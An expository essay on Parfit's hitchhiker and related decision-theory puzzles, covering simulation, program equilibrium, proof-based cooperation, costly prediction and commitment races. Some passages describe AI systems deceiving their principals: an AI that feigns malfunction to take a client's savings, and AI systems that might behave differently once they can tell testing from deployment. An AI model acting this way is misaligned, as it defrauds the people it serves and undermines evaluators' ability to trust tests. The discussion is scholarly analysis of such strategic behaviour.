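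The copy must be unable to tell that it is a copy. Otherwise a CDT hitchhiker would pay in the simulation and refuse in town, and the driver would lose g on every trip. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that a simulation would no longer serve its purpose if its subject could recognise it.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently in the real interaction but looks the same to the other side, then reading or testing programs adds no stable outcomes beyond the equilibria of the original game. The driver therefore doesn't give the hitchhiker a ride. This condition holds when the driver observes only how a program behaves on test inputs, because the hitchhiker can change its behaviour on every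 other input without her noticing.

A convincing town is harder to build for some hitchhikers than for others. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give an easy case in which two donors each submit a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a sum of money. Nothing in the numbers distinguishes a test from the real donation. If the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, the tester would have to build an indistinguishable replica of the banks' systems. A human hitchhiker would be even harder to fool, since he might remember details of the town that the driver left out.

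The copy must also care about the real hitchhiker. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that this may be the weak point. In the usual story, the hitchhiker is perfectly selfish, and a selfish copy that suspects it is a copy has no obvious reason to care about a stranger in the desert who shares its memories. It might prefer to keep its simulated $1,000 for as long as the simulation lasts. The assumption is easier to defend for an artificial agent, because its designer can specify that only real-world events matter to it. Kovarik and colleagues assume this.

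Finally, philosophers disagree about how the hitchhiker should divide his credence. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the dispute with a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. On tails she simulates the agent and follows the result, and on heads she fills the box or leaves it empty at random. "Halfing" assigns credence 1/2 to each side of the coin and divides it equally among the agents on that side, so the agent has credence 1/4 that it is simulated. "Thirding" divides credence equally among the three occasions on which the agent might find itself choosing, so the agent has credence 1/3 that it is simulated. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice without remembering the other waking.

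The figures change for the hitchhiker because he sees the town only if he gets a ride. With the same coin-tossing driver, 100 stranded hitchhikers who would pay lead to 50 copies in town and 75 real arrivals on average, so thirding gives a credence of 40% in being a copy. Halfing gives one third, once the hitchhiker rules out the case where no one sees the town.

Either credence is hundreds of times the 0.1% he needs in order to pay. Under thirding, his credence falls to that threshold only when the driver's accuracy drops to about 0.50025. To five decimal places, this is also the accuracy above which payers do better than refusers on average. So when the driver makes copies, a CDT hitchhiker with suitable beliefs and concerns pays at almost exactly the same accuracies as a UDT hitchhiker.

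### Drivers who make no copy

The agreement ends when nobody runs a copy. If the driver reads faces, the hitchhiker he observes knows he is in the desert, even while imagining the town. Once the hitchhiker sees the town, he can be certain that the ride is over, so a CDT hitchhiker refuses to pay. The same holds if the driver consults records of similar travellers, or proves what the hitchhiker's program will return in town, since a proof can establish this without anyone running the program.

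A UDT hitchhiker pays the face-reader and the theorem-prover because his disposition to pay makes the face honest or the theorem true. He pays even if he is certain that he is the real hitchhiker, whereas a CDT hitchhiker refuses once he has proof that he is. UDT's verdict is less clear when the driver predicts from statistics. If the driver goes by accent, the hitchhiker's plan does not affect the forecast, but it might still be evidence about people with his accent. The verdict then depends on whether UDT ranks plans by what they cause or by what they are evidence for. Cooper and colleagues raise a similar issue with a predictor who examines the agent's DNA at birth. From any standpoint after birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes, so they use an evidential standard for the best policy.

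Cooper and colleagues also consider whether an agent should identify with a prediction of itself even when nobody simulates the agent. If something is sure to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat that thing as a copy and allow that the agent itself might be an entity in the predictor's mind. The hitchhiker would then have to give some credence to being the driver's thought about him. That is much harder to accept than being a running program, since a driver's quick judgement need not contain anyone who sees a cash machine.

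Their mathematical results don't depend on accepting it. They represent the predictor by a function from the agent's probability of each act to the predictor's response, and look for self-locating credences under which CDT approves the best policy. If the function is differentiable, such credences exist, although CDT may approve other policies as well. For some functions that jump, no reasonable rule for assigning credences always works. A driver who stopped only for hitchhikers at least 90% likely to pay would have a response function with such a jump. The jump isn't a problem for UDT, because UDT compares whole policies.

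### When each side consults the other

A driver who runs a copy of the ordinary hitchhiker gets an answer after one run. The copy believes it has already had the ride, so it doesn't need to predict the driver, and the chain of predictions stops there.

The chain can continue if the hitchhiker has to commit the money before he knows whether she will stop. Suppose he leaves his bank a program that decides whether to transfer c, the driver uses a program to decide whether to make the trip, and each program can read the other. If he pays and she leaves, he is c poorer and she is c richer. With V > c > g, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Refusing is better for him whatever she does, and leaving is better for her whatever he does, but both prefer a paid ride to no ride. He now has a good reason to forecast what she will do, and each might try to do so by running the other's program:

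```
driver(hitchhiker):
    if hitchhiker(driver) = PAY: return RIDE
    otherwise: return LEAVE

hitchhiker(driver):
    if driver(hitchhiker) = RIDE: return PAY
    otherwise: return REFUSE
```

To find out whether the hitchhiker will pay, the driver's program runs his program, which runs hers, which runs his again. Neither program ever returns an answer, even though a paid ride and no ride would both be consistent with the code. The regress arises only because his choice depends on how she would treat him in particular. If he instead tested her program on a dummy hitchhiker that always refuses to pay, the dummy would answer at once and the chain would end.

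Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 to study games of this kind. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that can read each other, where neither player gains by submitting a different program. His solution avoids the regress by comparing the programs' texts. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Because the hitchhiker and the driver have different roles, each of their programs would instead check the other against an agreed text.

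This is enough to make paid rides an equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a more general result, that any outcome is a program equilibrium if the players could reach it by independent choices and it gives each of them at least what they could secure against hostile opponents. But the agreement is fragile, because two programs that differ only in an irrelevant line will defect against each other. An extra comment in the code could therefore leave the hitchhiker in the desert.

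Program equilibrium also avoids the dispute about what to do in town. Each author chooses a program before the other side reads it, so the choice causes the other program's response. A CDT author would submit a program that pays, just as a CDT hitchhiker would bind himself to pay if he could.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) ends the regress by adding a first line to each program. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately; otherwise, it runs the other program. The driver's new line is "with probability ε, return RIDE", and the hitchhiker's is "with probability ε, return PAY".

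Here is one run with ε = 0.05, where a program cooperates immediately if it draws a random number below 0.05:

1. The driver's program draws 0.62 and runs the hitchhiker's.
2. The hitchhiker's program draws 0.31 and runs a new copy of the driver's.
3. That copy draws 0.03 and returns RIDE without running anything.
4. The hitchhiker's program receives RIDE and returns PAY.
5. The driver's program receives PAY and returns RIDE.

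The bank then runs the hitchhiker's program with fresh random numbers. That chain also ends in cooperation, however deep it goes, and every level above copies the answer. The average chain contains 20 program runs, which matters if the driver pays for each one.

A hitchhiker whose program always refuses gets a ride only 5% of the time, which is worth $50,000 on average, compared with $999,000 for the program above. A hitchhiker running the program above has no reason to switch to always refusing as long as ε is below 1 − c/V. The driver has no reason to switch to always leaving as long as ε is below 1 − g/c, which is 90% with g = $100. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The program copies between levels of simulation instead of between rounds.

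These programs respond to what the other program does, so a stray comment in its source code makes no difference. They work less well with three parties. If a rescue needed two drivers, each program would have to run two others, each of those would run two more, and for small ε the simulations would multiply faster than random stopping could end them. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deep the simulation goes. They prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based method reaches every outcome that Tennenholtz's does.

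### Proving what the other will do

The programs can also predict each other without running each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate and otherwise defects. If the driver and the hitchhiker both use this rule, she gives him a ride only if she finds a proof that he will pay, and he pays only if he finds a proof that she will give him the ride.

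Both programs cooperate, although each may seem to be waiting for the other. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement "she gives the ride and he pays". If S is provable, both programs will find the proofs they are searching for, so she will give the ride and he will pay. The proof system can verify this conditional from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both searches therefore succeed, and she gives the ride and he pays.

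Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the argument to programs that consider only proofs up to length k. Two such programs cooperate if k is large enough, and defect if k is too small for any proof to fit.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that people's intuitions about such programs can be badly wrong. They presented the cautious rule, "defect unless you can prove cooperation", to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and asked what it does against itself. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the proof search would reach its limit and the program would defect. Most expected an endless chain of proofs about proofs, too long for any limit. In fact the program cooperates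 if the limit is high enough, because the proof can avoid that chain by using a statement that refers to itself.

The generous rule, "cooperate unless you can prove defection", defects against itself once k is large, because mutual defection is now the self-fulfilling prediction. This is surprising because the rule never takes advantage of a cooperator and seems more likely to reach an agreement. With a limit of only ten characters, the same rule cooperates with any program, even one that always defects, because no proof of defection is that short.

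When the cautious program meets the generous one, the cautious program defects and the generous one cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The table applies these results to the bargain, with the same large k on both sides.

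| | Hitchhiker refuses unless he can prove she gives a ride | Hitchhiker pays unless he can prove she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver leaves unless she can prove he pays** | Ride and payment | Payment but no ride |
| **Driver gives a ride unless she can prove he refuses** | Ride but no payment | Neither |

Two parties who can read each other therefore strike the bargain if both follow the cautious rule, but not if both follow the generous one. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first switch from the generous rule to the cautious one.

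They also study conditional rules. One cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too", and it cooperates both with itself and with the cautious rule. Another defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues listed it as an easy exercise that this second rule cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects. Suppose a hitchhiker uses this rule with a driver who takes everyone. Since she never leaves anyone behind, "if I pay, she leaves me behind" is true only if he doesn't pay, so his program is in effect searching for a proof that it will refuse to pay. Finding such a proof would make it refuse, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and he refuses.

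FairBot has a different weakness, in that it pays even a driver who would have given a ride to someone who wouldn't pay. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proposes PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. A hitchhiker using PrudentBot would pay only drivers who make the ride depend on payment.

Proof-based programs can handle differences in wording and even in programming language, but they must be able to prove things about each other. Cooper and colleagues, in their paper on program equilibria, note that this may be impossible if one program is a large neural network, though the other side could still run it. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that simulates with random stopping and one that searches for proofs can cooperate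 in equilibrium, so a driver who runs copies can cooperate with a hitchhiker who proves theorems. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines programs written by language models.

### Simulating both sides together

Kovarik and colleagues treat the agents as the players, not the programmers who write their code. A device simulates the interaction between the hitchhiker and the driver and shows both of them the result before they choose. A single simulation doesn't help. An agent that has seen a simulation knows it is in the real world, where defecting can no longer change what the other does, so the hitchhiker refuses to pay and the driver leaves.

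The device therefore has to be recursive. The simulated pair also watch a simulation, in which another pair watch a further simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device fails to start a further simulation, and the pair at that level must choose without seeing anything. Each pair above them then sees everything that happened at the levels below.

A hitchhiker in this arrangement might see three nested runs that all ended in a paid ride. He knows how many levels are below him but not how many are above. The chance that none are above, which would make him the real hitchhiker, is 1% however many runs he has seen. Suppose both parties cooperate until they see a defection and defect ever after. If he refuses to pay, he saves $1,000 in the 1% case and loses the real hitchhiker a ride worth $999,000 after payment in the other 99%, for an average loss of $989,000.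 Refusing is better only if the chance of stopping is above 1 − c/V, the same bound as for Oesterheld's programs.

The arrangement is equivalent to repeating the bargain with an uncertain end, where the deepest simulation is the first round and the real choice is the last. It also removes most of the dispute over credences. Halfing and thirding disagree when someone might face the same choice more than once without being able to tell the occasions apart. Here the hitchhiker can tell them apart by the number of runs below each one, so most rules, including thirding and a version of halfing called double halfing, give the same answer.

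The equivalence also brings in the drawbacks of repeated games. Many outcomes become stable, including very unequal ones, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use a simulation device only if everyone gains, since each party has to agree to let it simulate their agent. A known limit on the number of simulations is a more serious problem for this bargain. A hitchhiker who sees the maximum number of runs below him knows that he is real, so he refuses to pay, and the driver, who also knows it, leaves. One level down, cooperating can no longer affect what happens above, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies at each level down to the deepest, so no hitchhiker gets a ride.

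## Equilibria when the driver must pay to predict

If every hitchhiker is going to pay, a driver who has to buy each forecast saves money by giving rides without one. But then hitchhikers who would refuse to pay get rides too, so hitchhikers have a reason to refuse. It is therefore not an equilibrium for every hitchhiker to pay and the driver never to buy a forecast.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) work out what happens when the driver is strategic and each simulation costs her s.

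### The simulate action

The model adds one action, "simulate", to an ordinary game in which two players choose at the same time. Only the first player can take it. If she does, she gives up a fixed amount of her payoff, learns exactly what the other player will do, and plays her best response. The other player either doesn't find out whether she simulated him or cannot react to it.

Whether simulating is worth the money depends on its value of information. This is what she would get on average if she always saw the other player's action before choosing, minus what she gets from her best choice without looking. If π(b) is the probability that the other player takes action b, and u(a, b) is her payoff when she answers with a, then

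value of information = Σ π(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ π(b) · u(a, b),

where each maximum is over her own actions a. If this is above the cost, she always simulates, and if it is below, she never does. So in any equilibrium where she simulates only some of the time, the value of information equals the cost exactly.

The example in the paper is a trust game, with sums in thousands of dollars. Alice has 100 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If Bobble cooperates, they split a profit of 50. If Bobble defects, the AI pretends to malfunction and Bobble takes all 150. Without simulation, Alice walks away and neither gains anything. If she can pay a programmer 7 to run the AI in a sandbox first, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly.

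Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

- Trusting blindly gives Alice 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25. Simulating gives her 0.93 × 25 − 7, which is also 16.25.
- Cooperating always gives Bobble 25. Defecting gives it 150 when Alice doesn't simulate, which is one time in six, so it also averages 25.

Compared with no deal, Alice gains 16.25 and Bobble gains 25.

### One check in 50,000

For the hitchhiker, let V = $1,000,000, c = $20, g = $10 and s = $1. He leaves a program at his bank that will either pay or refuse when he reaches town, and the driver can run it before deciding whether to give him a ride. The table gives the driver's payoff first.

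| Driver's action | Program pays | Program refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Give a ride without checking | $10, $999,980 | −$10, $1,000,000 |
| Simulate, then give a ride only to a payer | $9, $999,980 | −$1, $0 |
| Leave | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Let x be the share of hitchhikers whose programs refuse to pay. Simulating a hitchhiker costs the driver s and saves her an average of xg in wasted trips, so she is indifferent when xg = s, or x = s/g = 10%. She then nets $8 on average either way, since an unchecked ride gives 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 and simulating gives 0.9 × $10 − $1.

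If the driver simulates the hitchhiker with probability σ, a hitchhiker who pays always gets V − c. One who refuses gets V only when the driver doesn't simulate, for an expected payoff of (1 − σ)V. The two payoffs are equal when σ = c/V, or one encounter in 50,000.

Checking this rarely is enough because the hitchhiker is risking a million dollars to save $20. Bobble risks only its 25 for a chance at 150, so Alice has to simulate most of the time. At the more usual price of $1,000, the driver would have to check one hitchhiker in 1,000.

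Drivers check so rarely that only one stranded hitchhiker in 500,000 is a refuser who gets checked. The driver also spends almost nothing on simulations. She nets $8 on average instead of $10 because a tenth of her passengers don't pay their $20.

### Cheaper checks, but no more of them

In this equilibrium, the driver doesn't check more often when simulation gets cheaper. Her checking rate has to keep hitchhikers indifferent between paying and refusing, and the cost of a check doesn't affect their payoffs. Cheaper simulation reduces the number of refusers instead, because fewer of them are now enough to make a check worth its cost.

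| Cost of simulating | Hitchhikers who refuse | Encounters with a check | Driver nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1% | 1 in 50,000 | $9.80 |
| $1 | 10% | 1 in 50,000 | $8 |
| $3 | 30% | 1 in 50,000 | $4 |
| $5 | 50% | 1 in 50,000 | $0 |

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds generally. As the cost varies, the simulator's strategy stays constant and the other player's strategy changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the kind of equilibrium changes. In the hitchhiker's case, the driver keeps all the savings from cheaper simulation, and hitchhikers average $999,980 at every cost in the table.

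The last such change comes when checking costs $5. The value of checking rises with the share of refusers until half of hitchhikers refuse, when an unchecked ride is no longer worth giving. Beyond that point, a driver who doesn't check leaves, so checking is useful only for finding the remaining payers, and its value falls as they become fewer. The peak value is g(c − g)/c, or $5, so at any higher cost the driver never checks and nobody gets a ride.

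An older paper, *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg 2000), found the same pattern in a population. In its model, trustworthy people compete with untrustworthy ones, and people who can detect trustworthiness, at a cost, compete with people who can't. At the one mixed point where all the types do equally well, the detection cost sets the share of untrustworthy people but not the share of detectors. However, the population circles this point instead of settling there, with the numbers of untrustworthy people and detectors changing in turn. This is a reason to doubt that real drivers and hitchhikers would stay near the equilibrium, particularly when it requires a checking rate as exact as one in 50,000. Every hitchhiker would do best to pay if drivers checked slightly more often than that, and to refuse if they checked slightly less often.

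### Why some hitchhikers have to refuse

A hitchhiker wants the driver to know that he always pays, but a driver who is sure of this won't pay to confirm it. Economists found the same problem in games where a leader moves first and a follower can pay to see the move. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, explain that a follower who can work out the leader's move never pays to see it, however low the cost. The leader's move then cannot influence the follower, so moving first is worth nothing.

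Leaders can avoid this by being unpredictable. Morgan and Várdy summarise an earlier paper by Várdy, which showed that in games with finitely many actions, randomising restores the value of moving first if looking reduces the follower's payoff by a small enough amount. The hitchhiker's 10% refusal rate has this effect. Randomising does not work in the contests that Morgan and Várdy study, where rivals spend effort to win a prize, because the leader always has a single best level of effort and chooses it, so the follower never looks.

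Morgan and Vardy (2013) extend the negative result to many standard games, including models of firms that set prices or quantities. They also find that the value of commitment returns when players are less than fully rational. Something similar would happen among hitchhikers. Suppose 15% of them stubbornly refuse to pay, whatever the driver does. If everyone else pays, a check is worth $1.50 with the figures above and costs $1, so the driver checks everyone, which gives the others a good reason to pay. She leaves the stubborn ones in the desert and nets $7.50 on average.

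### The equilibrium with no ride

In another equilibrium, every hitchhiker refuses to pay and the driver leaves without checking. She has no reason to spend a dollar to learn what she already knows. A single hitchhiker who switched to a program that pays would gain nothing, because the driver wouldn't run it.

Kovařík and colleagues show that any equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when simulating costs at least as much as the information would be worth at that equilibrium. When everyone refuses, the information is worth nothing, so this equilibrium survives at any positive cost.

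Enough honest hitchhikers, who pay no matter what, can eliminate the equilibrium in which the driver never stops. If a share q are honest, simulating every hitchhiker earns the driver q(c − g) − s, even if all the others refuse to pay. This is positive when q exceeds s/(c − g), which is 10% here. Without simulation, she would stop only if more than half of hitchhikers were honest.

Paying the driver to simulate would also remove the equilibrium. If simulating earned her even a cent, she would do it every time, and every hitchhiker would choose to pay. But according to the 2024 sequel, such a subsidy probably would not work in practice, because the recipient would be tempted to keep the money and do a careless job.

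### When simulation helps and when it harms

The hitchhiker's problem belongs to a class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do strictly better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the second player could publicly commit to an action before the first player chose. The hitchhiker would commit to paying. They prove that in every such game, except some with ties in the first player's best responses, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach this equilibrium.

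Outside this class, simulation can help one player and hurt the other. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never hurt the player who simulates. Suppose Bob picks a whole number, and Alice wins a dollar from him if she guesses it but pays him a dollar if she doesn't. Bob wants it to be as expensive as possible for Alice to simulate him.

The option to simulate can even hurt the player who has it. In one of the paper's games, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1 in the only equilibrium without simulation. Bob has another action that he would take only if Alice could see it by simulating him, and her best response to it gives her 1 and him 2. Free simulation therefore adds an equilibrium in which Alice is worse off, and if someone subsidises simulation, her better equilibrium disappears. If the price of the ride were not already set, a hitchhiker could similarly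 commit in advance to paying only a low one.

Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose Alice and Bob can start a business that earns each of them 100, after which Bob puts his share in an account with a four-letter password. Normally Alice wouldn't try to guess it, since a wrong guess means prison. If she can simulate Bob choosing the password with little effort, she will steal his share. Bob foresees this and turns the business down, so each of them misses out on 100.

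In some games, the best simulation cost is intermediate. The paper combines the password problem with a rigged guessing game that Bob can make Alice play instead. If simulation is free, Bob walks away because he fears theft. If the cost is too high for Alice ever to simulate him, she walks away because she fears the rigged game. At a cost of 101, simulating Bob is worthwhile to protect herself from the rigged game but not just to steal, and there is an equilibrium in which their average payoffs are about 100 and 75.

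Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation helps both players is computationally hard in general, so no simple test can sort all games into these groups. But when no two payoffs are equal and simulation subtracts little from the simulating player's payoff, each player uses at most two actions in equilibrium, and a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

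### Hitchhikers who toss a coin

So far, a driver who simulates the hitchhiker's program has learned exactly what it will do. But the program might decide by a random draw that she can't predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns only the probabilities. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, she learns only that, which doesn't help her win.

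This change eliminates the good equilibrium. Suppose a hitchhiker plans to submit a program that always pays. He could instead submit one that pays 99% of the time, and a driver who simulated it would still give him a ride. With c = $20 and g = $10, he can go down to 50%. The driver would need 55% to cover both the trip and the dollar she spent on simulating, but she has already spent the dollar when she sees the result, so she will give him a ride as long as his expected payment covers the trip. Since every hitchhiker can reason this way, a driver who simulates can never expect to get her dollar back. She therefore stops simulating, and the only equilibrium left is the one with no ride.

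Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games where the simulated player sees the other's move before responding, this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. They assume that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. The hitchhiker's problem is such a game, because when he decides whether to pay, he already knows that he got the ride.

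The result depends on the driver choosing her best response after she sees the probabilities. If she could commit in advance to leaving behind anyone less than 90% likely to pay, hitchhikers would have to meet that standard to get a ride. There would then be an equilibrium in which nine out of ten submit a program that pays 90% of the time, the rest submit one that never pays, and she nets $6.20. The hitchhiker could also solve the problem by proving that his program has no source of randomness. He would want to, since this would raise his average payoff from zero back to $999,980.

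The sequel identifies three kinds of game where simulation can help even though the random draws stay hidden:

- Alice can trust Bob partially, without his robot knowing how far she trusts it. In the example, full trust gives each of them 20 if the robot cooperates and costs Alice 100 if it defects, while partial trust gives each of them 10 and puts only 25 at risk. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88%, Alice switches from full to partial trust, which costs Bob money, so he has a reason to stop there.
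- The players have to settle on the same deal out of several, as well as trust each other. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, including that they favour different deals, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both.
- Cooperation depends on privacy. Bob can protect his account with a random password that Alice can't predict, while she can still check how trustworthy he is.

Partial trust hardly helps the hitchhiker. A driver could take him only as far as the nearest well, but the hitchhiker would see how far he had been taken and could make his payment depend on the distance, so the negative theorem would apply again.

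The 2023 model assumes that simulation is perfectly reliable, but the calculation is easy to repeat for a driver whose simulation of a fixed program is right 70% of the time. With V, c, g and s as before, she checks about one hitchhiker in 20,000, 40% of hitchhikers refuse to pay, and she nets $2. At 60% accuracy she nets nothing. A good equilibrium can therefore exist despite a fair amount of error, although the driver loses most of her profit.

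### What the hitchhiker has already decided

In both models, the hitchhiker fixes his program before the driver moves. When he reaches town, the program runs and he has nothing left to decide. As in program equilibrium, this assumes away both the temptation to refuse to pay and the dispute over what he should do at the cash machine.

The driver must also have the program that the hitchhiker will actually run. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, he might show her a fake, or replace the program after she has looked. If he can change his mind in town, she learns little about whether she will get her $20 from simulating his earlier plan.

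In later work, the agent again makes the choice. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and then decides whether to deploy another. As with the driver's copy of the hitchhiker, the system can't tell a well-designed test from deployment.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies similar problems but fixes the simulator's strategy, so only the agent makes a decision. In that setting, repeated tests screen out agents that sometimes misbehave, since the chance of passing every test shrinks exponentially with the number of tests. They also discipline agents that would like to misbehave, because any occasion might be a test.

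## Setting the price when both sides predict

In the version of the story that Yudkowsky made standard, the driver names the price and asks for only $100. A selfish driver has no reason to ask for so little. If she can predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, she can also predict the most he would pay, and ask for that.

### The highest price worth paying

Suppose the hitchhiker takes the price as given and pays whenever a policy of paying does better than a policy of refusing. As with a fixed price, that is when

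c < V(2p − 1)/p.

The table shows this ceiling for V = 100 and g = 10, and each side's expected payoff when the driver charges it.

| Driver's accuracy | Highest price | Hitchhiker expects | Driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33 | 40 | 14 |
| 70% | 57 | 30 | 33 |
| 90% | 89 | 10 | 71 |
| 98% | 98 | 2 | 86 |

At the ceiling price the hitchhiker expects (1 − p)V, the same as he would expect from refusing to pay and hoping to fool the driver. A more accurate driver rescues more of the people who would pay, but she also lowers what they could expect from refusing. With a driver who is right 98% of the time, nearly everyone willing to pay 98 gets home, but on average they are only about as well off as people who refuse.

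So the disposition that secures the rescue also lets the driver take almost the whole surplus. But the ceiling comes from comparing only two policies, paying what she asks and never paying. A hitchhiker can also set a limit, such as paying up to 55 and refusing to pay more. Whether that helps him depends on whether the driver adjusts her price in response to his limit.

### Why each side wants to be predictable

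Suppose both sides predict perfectly, so that any price between 10 and 100 leaves both better off than no ride. If the driver has committed to asking for 99, a hitchhiker who knows this does best to pay, since he gains 1 instead of nothing. If the hitchhiker has committed to paying at most 11, a driver who knows this does best to ask for 11, since she gains 1 instead of nothing. In each case, the side with the fixed policy gets 89 of the 90 available because the other side adapts to it.

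When the price was fixed, the driver's skill at prediction helped both parties, because it let her trust a hitchhiker who would pay. When the price is open, each party wants to hold firm on a price and wants the other to predict that. A driver who predicts that the hitchhiker will refuse anything over 11 might be worse off for knowing it, because she then has a reason to settle for 11.

When the price is open, paying a driver is also harder to distinguish from paying a blackmailer, and FDT's defenders treat the two differently. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a page on threats, points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both, the parties settle how much one of them will pay to avoid a bad outcome. A driver who would happily accept 55 but threatens to leave the hitchhiker in the desert unless she gets 99 is acting much like a blackmailer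 who threatens to reveal a secret.

### Nine for the cruder player

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game, credited to Vladimir Slepnev, in which better prediction makes a player poorer. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

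A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate him completely. He doesn't know how UDT works in detail but has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1 to avoid getting nothing. So he writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

The paper's version of UDT looks for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and chooses the first policy it can prove leads to the current outcome. Once it has worked out that the human writes 9, it can't prove that any number will earn it more than $1.

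Soares and Fallenstein call this result uncomfortable, since greater predictive power ought not to harm an agent. The human's ignorance has the same effect as moving first, because he never calculates what the agent will write, so its actual choice can't affect his decision to write 9. A policy of always writing 5 would earn the agent nothing from this human, but would earn it $5 from someone who could foresee the 5 and respond to it.

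The hitchhiker can be in either position. A stubborn hitchhiker who knows only that the driver is a good judge of character might resolve to pay 11 and no more, and a driver who judges him correctly accepts the 11. But this works only if the other player gives way, and two humans who each write 9, expecting the other to adapt, get nothing.

### Commitment races

Agents who care only about the consequences of their next act give in to a firm enough demand, and they make such demands of anyone they expect to give in. This rewards committing first. If each side commits without knowing about the other's commitment, they may be stuck with an outcome that is terrible for both. Decision theorists call this the commitment races problem.

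Suppose the driver and the hitchhiker can each hold out or be flexible. A driver who holds out insists on 80, and a hitchhiker who holds out refuses to pay more than 30. A flexible party accepts the price of one who holds out, and two flexible parties agree on 55. The payoffs are as follows, with the hitchhiker's first.

| | Driver holds out | Driver is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Hitchhiker holds out** | 0, 0 | 70, 20 |
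| **Hitchhiker is flexible** | 20, 70 | 45, 45 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which two motorists drive straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose each party thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will hold out. Holding out is then worth 35 on average and being flexible is worth 32.5, so both hold out and the hitchhiker stays in the desert, even though both calculated correctly. At these payoffs, holding out is better whenever the other side has less than a 5/9 chance of holding out.

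In a commitment race, a commitment comes first if the other side takes it into account before deciding, even if it is made later in time. The other side can do that by simulating it or just by thinking about the incentives. Once the hitchhiker has concluded that the driver will hold out, his best response is to give way. He therefore has a reason to settle his limit before thinking too hard about her, and she has the same reason to settle her price. They would do better if both learned more before committing, but each can gain by being the one who stops learning early.

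Two well-intentioned AI systems can still end up fighting. Suppose each resolves to resist bullying and to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One measures fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both rules give a price of 55 for the hitchhiker and the driver, but they differ in many other bargains. When they do, each system treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they fight.

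### Does updatelessness end the race?

Being updateless does not guarantee a deal, even though an updateless agent has in effect already committed to a plan and might seem to have no need to race. The agent follows the plan that is best according to its prior, the probabilities it had before learning anything. A UDT hitchhiker who starts out thinking that half of all drivers hold out will plan to hold out too. If he then discovers that this driver is holding out, he still keeps to his plan, so they reach no deal and he dies.

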